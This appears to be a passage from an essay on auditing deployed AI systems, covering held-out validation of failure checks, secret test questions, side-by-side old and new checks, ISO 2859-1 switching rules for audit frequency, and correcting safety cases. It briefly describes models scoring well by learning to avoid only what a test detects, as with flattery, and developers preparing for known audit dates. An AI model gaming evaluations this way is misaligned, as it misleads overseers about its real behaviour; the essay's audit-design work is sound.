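Developers also have to keep records long enough to investigate failures that are discovered late. When an audit's sensitivity is low, failures often go undetected for more than a year, so a developer that deletes its logs after a year may have none from when the failure began. But keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on users' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep configuration records for the life of the product, since they are small and contain little personal information, and to keep only a random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed.

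### Testing the revised check

The auditor should set aside some of the confirmed failures before designing the new check. With 60 independent cases, 30 could guide the design and 30 could test it. If the check flags all 30 test cases, that is just enough to show a sensitivity of at least 90%. About 60 healthy cases with no flags would show that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Some of the healthy cases should closely resemble the failure, such as a reply that praises a good plan.

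*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a similar procedure for filters that select records for closer review. The user fixes the filter before seeing the labels, decides in advance what share of missed cases is acceptable, and then examines a random sample of the records the filter excluded.

The paper also corrects for trying several filters, because one of them may do well by luck. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the excluded records contain the failure, an auditor needs to check about 300 of them and find the failure in none. With five filters, the auditor needs to check about 460 excluded records per filter to keep the same overall confidence.

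This procedure arguably fits the audit to the last failure. Anthropic's tests for unexpected characters, for example, would not have caught the routing bug. Such tests still have some value because similar faults come back, as Anthropic found with its token-selection software.

To avoid making the check too narrow, the auditor can test it on variations of the failure, for example in another language, on another topic or in a longer conversation. The auditor should also look for other parts of the product that the tests bypass, which Anthropic apparently didn't do after its 2025 bugs. Some of the budget, perhaps a fifth, should go to reading by people who aren't looking for anything in particular.

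Another objection is that developers will train on the new test, on purpose or because its questions end up in their training data. Bajaj points out that the usual measurements cannot distinguish the resulting high scores from a real improvement. As with GPT-5 and flattery, the model may have learned to avoid only the behavior the test detects.

The auditor can publish some of the questions, keep the rest secret, and write new ones after the developer has collected its training data. If a model passes 95% of 200 published questions but only 80% of 200 equally difficult secret ones, the gap is far too large to be chance. Secret questions make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test is fair, so an independent body could hold the questions and report on their quality.

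### Running the old and new checks side by side

Suppose the old check found failures in 1% of conversations in March and the new one finds them in 3% in June. The system may have become worse, or the new check may recognize more failures. If the auditor runs both checks on the same June conversations and the old one still finds 1%, the system has probably not changed much. A more conclusive test is to run the new check on stored conversations from March and compare the result with June's 3%.

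Auditors who skip this step can no longer follow trends. For example, readers can't compare OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance from one report to the next.

A long series of comparable results doesn't justify keeping an outdated test. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same dilemma in classifying AI incidents. Frequent changes to the categories make it hard to compare years, but a classification by technology that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Running the old and new versions of the test together for one or two audits preserves most of the comparison with limited extra work.

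If auditors add a check after every incident and never remove one, costs and false alarms will keep growing. With fifty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of audits of a healthy system would raise at least one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that somebody has to sort through these alerts, and that balancing sensitivity against workload may become harder as monitoring expands.

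The auditor could lower each check's false-alarm probability, as in the comparison of Claude's server groups, but this usually reduces sensitivity or requires larger samples, so it is better to have fewer checks. If the new check flags every known positive that the old one flags in the side-by-side run, the auditor can retire the old one. A long period without flags is not a good enough reason to retire a check, because the failure it detects could still happen.

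### Resetting the interval

Once the auditor has measured the new check's sensitivity, the earlier formulas give a reasonable long-term interval. Right after a repair, though, nobody knows whether it will last. Factories face a similar problem after a bad batch and use switching rules to decide how strictly to inspect later batches.

The best-known rules are in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting products in batches, or lots. An inspector examines a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the number of defective items is low enough. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard, gives two purposes for the rules: to protect the buyer if quality gets worse, and to reward a consistently good producer with cheaper inspection. The table shows the rules of the 1999 edition as given in IFS's software documentation,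 *Acceptance Sampling*.

| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | Five acceptances in a row |
| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30, steady production and approval by the responsible authority |
| Reduced to normal | One rejection, irregular production or another good reason |
| Tightened to discontinued | Five rejections during tightened inspection |

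Each passing lot adds two or three points to the switching score, depending on the sampling plan, and a rejection resets the score to zero. A producer needs 10 to 15 passing lots in a row to qualify for reduced inspection.

Several of these ideas carry over to AI. The 1999 edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* already listed data, records and administrative procedures among the things the method could be applied to. Agreeing on the rules in advance prevents arguments after a bad result about whether it was serious enough to act on. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, adds the sensible condition that inspection returns to normal only if the producer has corrected the cause of the problem. A new model or tool should end a relaxed audit schedule, just as irregular production ends reduced inspection.

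The food-container rules don't allow a second inspection of a rejected lot until the producer has reworked it, except on appeal. An AI developer should follow the same rule instead of repeating a failed audit until the system passes. In the worked example, a failing system has a 55% chance of passing one audit and a 91% chance of passing at least one of three.

Those rules also let inspectors skip half or three quarters of a reliable producer's lots, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flow diagram for skip lot sampling and inspection* requires them to choose the lots at random rather than take every other one. Unpredictable dates would be useful in AI audits too, since a developer that knows the date can prepare.

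The main problem with applying the switching rules to AI is that they respond only to rejections. A check that can't detect a failure accepts every lot, and the producer would qualify for reduced inspection after at most 15 acceptances. When a missed failure comes to light, the auditor should therefore count as a rejection every past audit that should have caught it. If the failure was present at two of the last five audits, the schedule switches to tightened inspection immediately.

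Tightened inspection also means inspecting more strictly for the same defects. For food shipments of up to 6,000 containers, the single-sample plan for critical defects doubles the sample from 84 containers to 168 and still allows no critical defects. If 1% of containers have a critical defect, this raises the chance of finding one from 57% to 82%. A larger sample doesn't help catch a defect that isn't on the inspector's list, so an AI auditor has to repair the check before tightening the schedule.

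Finally, the rules assume a long series of similar lots. ISO intends them for one producer using one process, and eCFR's *Description and qualification* allows skipped inspections only if all lots can be expected to have essentially the same quality. AI products rarely stay the same long enough to meet this condition. Five quarterly audits take more than a year, and a developer may release several new models in that time. It seems better to treat a week's conversations as a lot and to restart the count after every material change.

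The number of consecutive passes required after a repair should depend on the audit's sensitivity, rather than always being five. If the failure in the worked example were still present after a supposed repair, the original audit would have a 5% chance of passing the system five times in a row. The more sensitive check would have only about a 3% chance of passing it twice in a row.

### Correcting published claims

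After an appeal inspection of food containers, the inspector issues a new certificate that supersedes the old one and states the old one's number and date. Anyone who holds the old certificate can then find out that it is no longer valid. An AI auditor should replace the old audit report in the same way, and also explain what the audit missed, which versions of the system were affected and how sensitive the old check really was.

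The correction will often weaken a claim without reversing it. Suppose the auditor in the worked example had found no failures in 400 conversations and assumed that the check recognized every failure. By the rule of three, the auditor would have published the claim that, with 95% confidence, at most 0.75% of conversations contain the failure. If the check's sensitivity is 0.3, the same result supports a weaker limit of 2.5%, and if the check scores the failure as acceptable, the result supports no limit.

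Corrections are easier if the developer maintains a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Each claim should list the audits and checks it depends on. When a check turns out to have missed a failure, the developer can find every claim that relied on it, mark those claims as unsupported, and decide whether to keep the system in use while the auditor gathers new evidence.

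Owotogbe and colleagues say a robustness claim should include the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for success. Evidence for one set of conditions doesn't establish the claim for others, and it can go out of date when the model, the data or the way people use the system changes. An audit framework should therefore specify in advance when to revisit a conclusion. Practitioners largely agreed with the paper's requirements, but nobody has yet tested how well these requirements work in real audits.

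A developer can also edit a safety case until it looks complete. Keeping every earlier version, with the date and reason for each change, makes this easier to notice.

All of this depends on auditors being willing to admit a miss, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason not to. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete in the same way, by doing the minimum quickly and cheaply.

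Assigning auditors to developers at random would remove the reward for leniency. But Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. A public body could keep some of that competition by testing every auditor on the same secret set of known positives and healthy systems, and assigning more work to those that do best. However auditors are assigned, the look-back review after a missed failure should go to a different auditor, because the original one would be investigating its own mistake.
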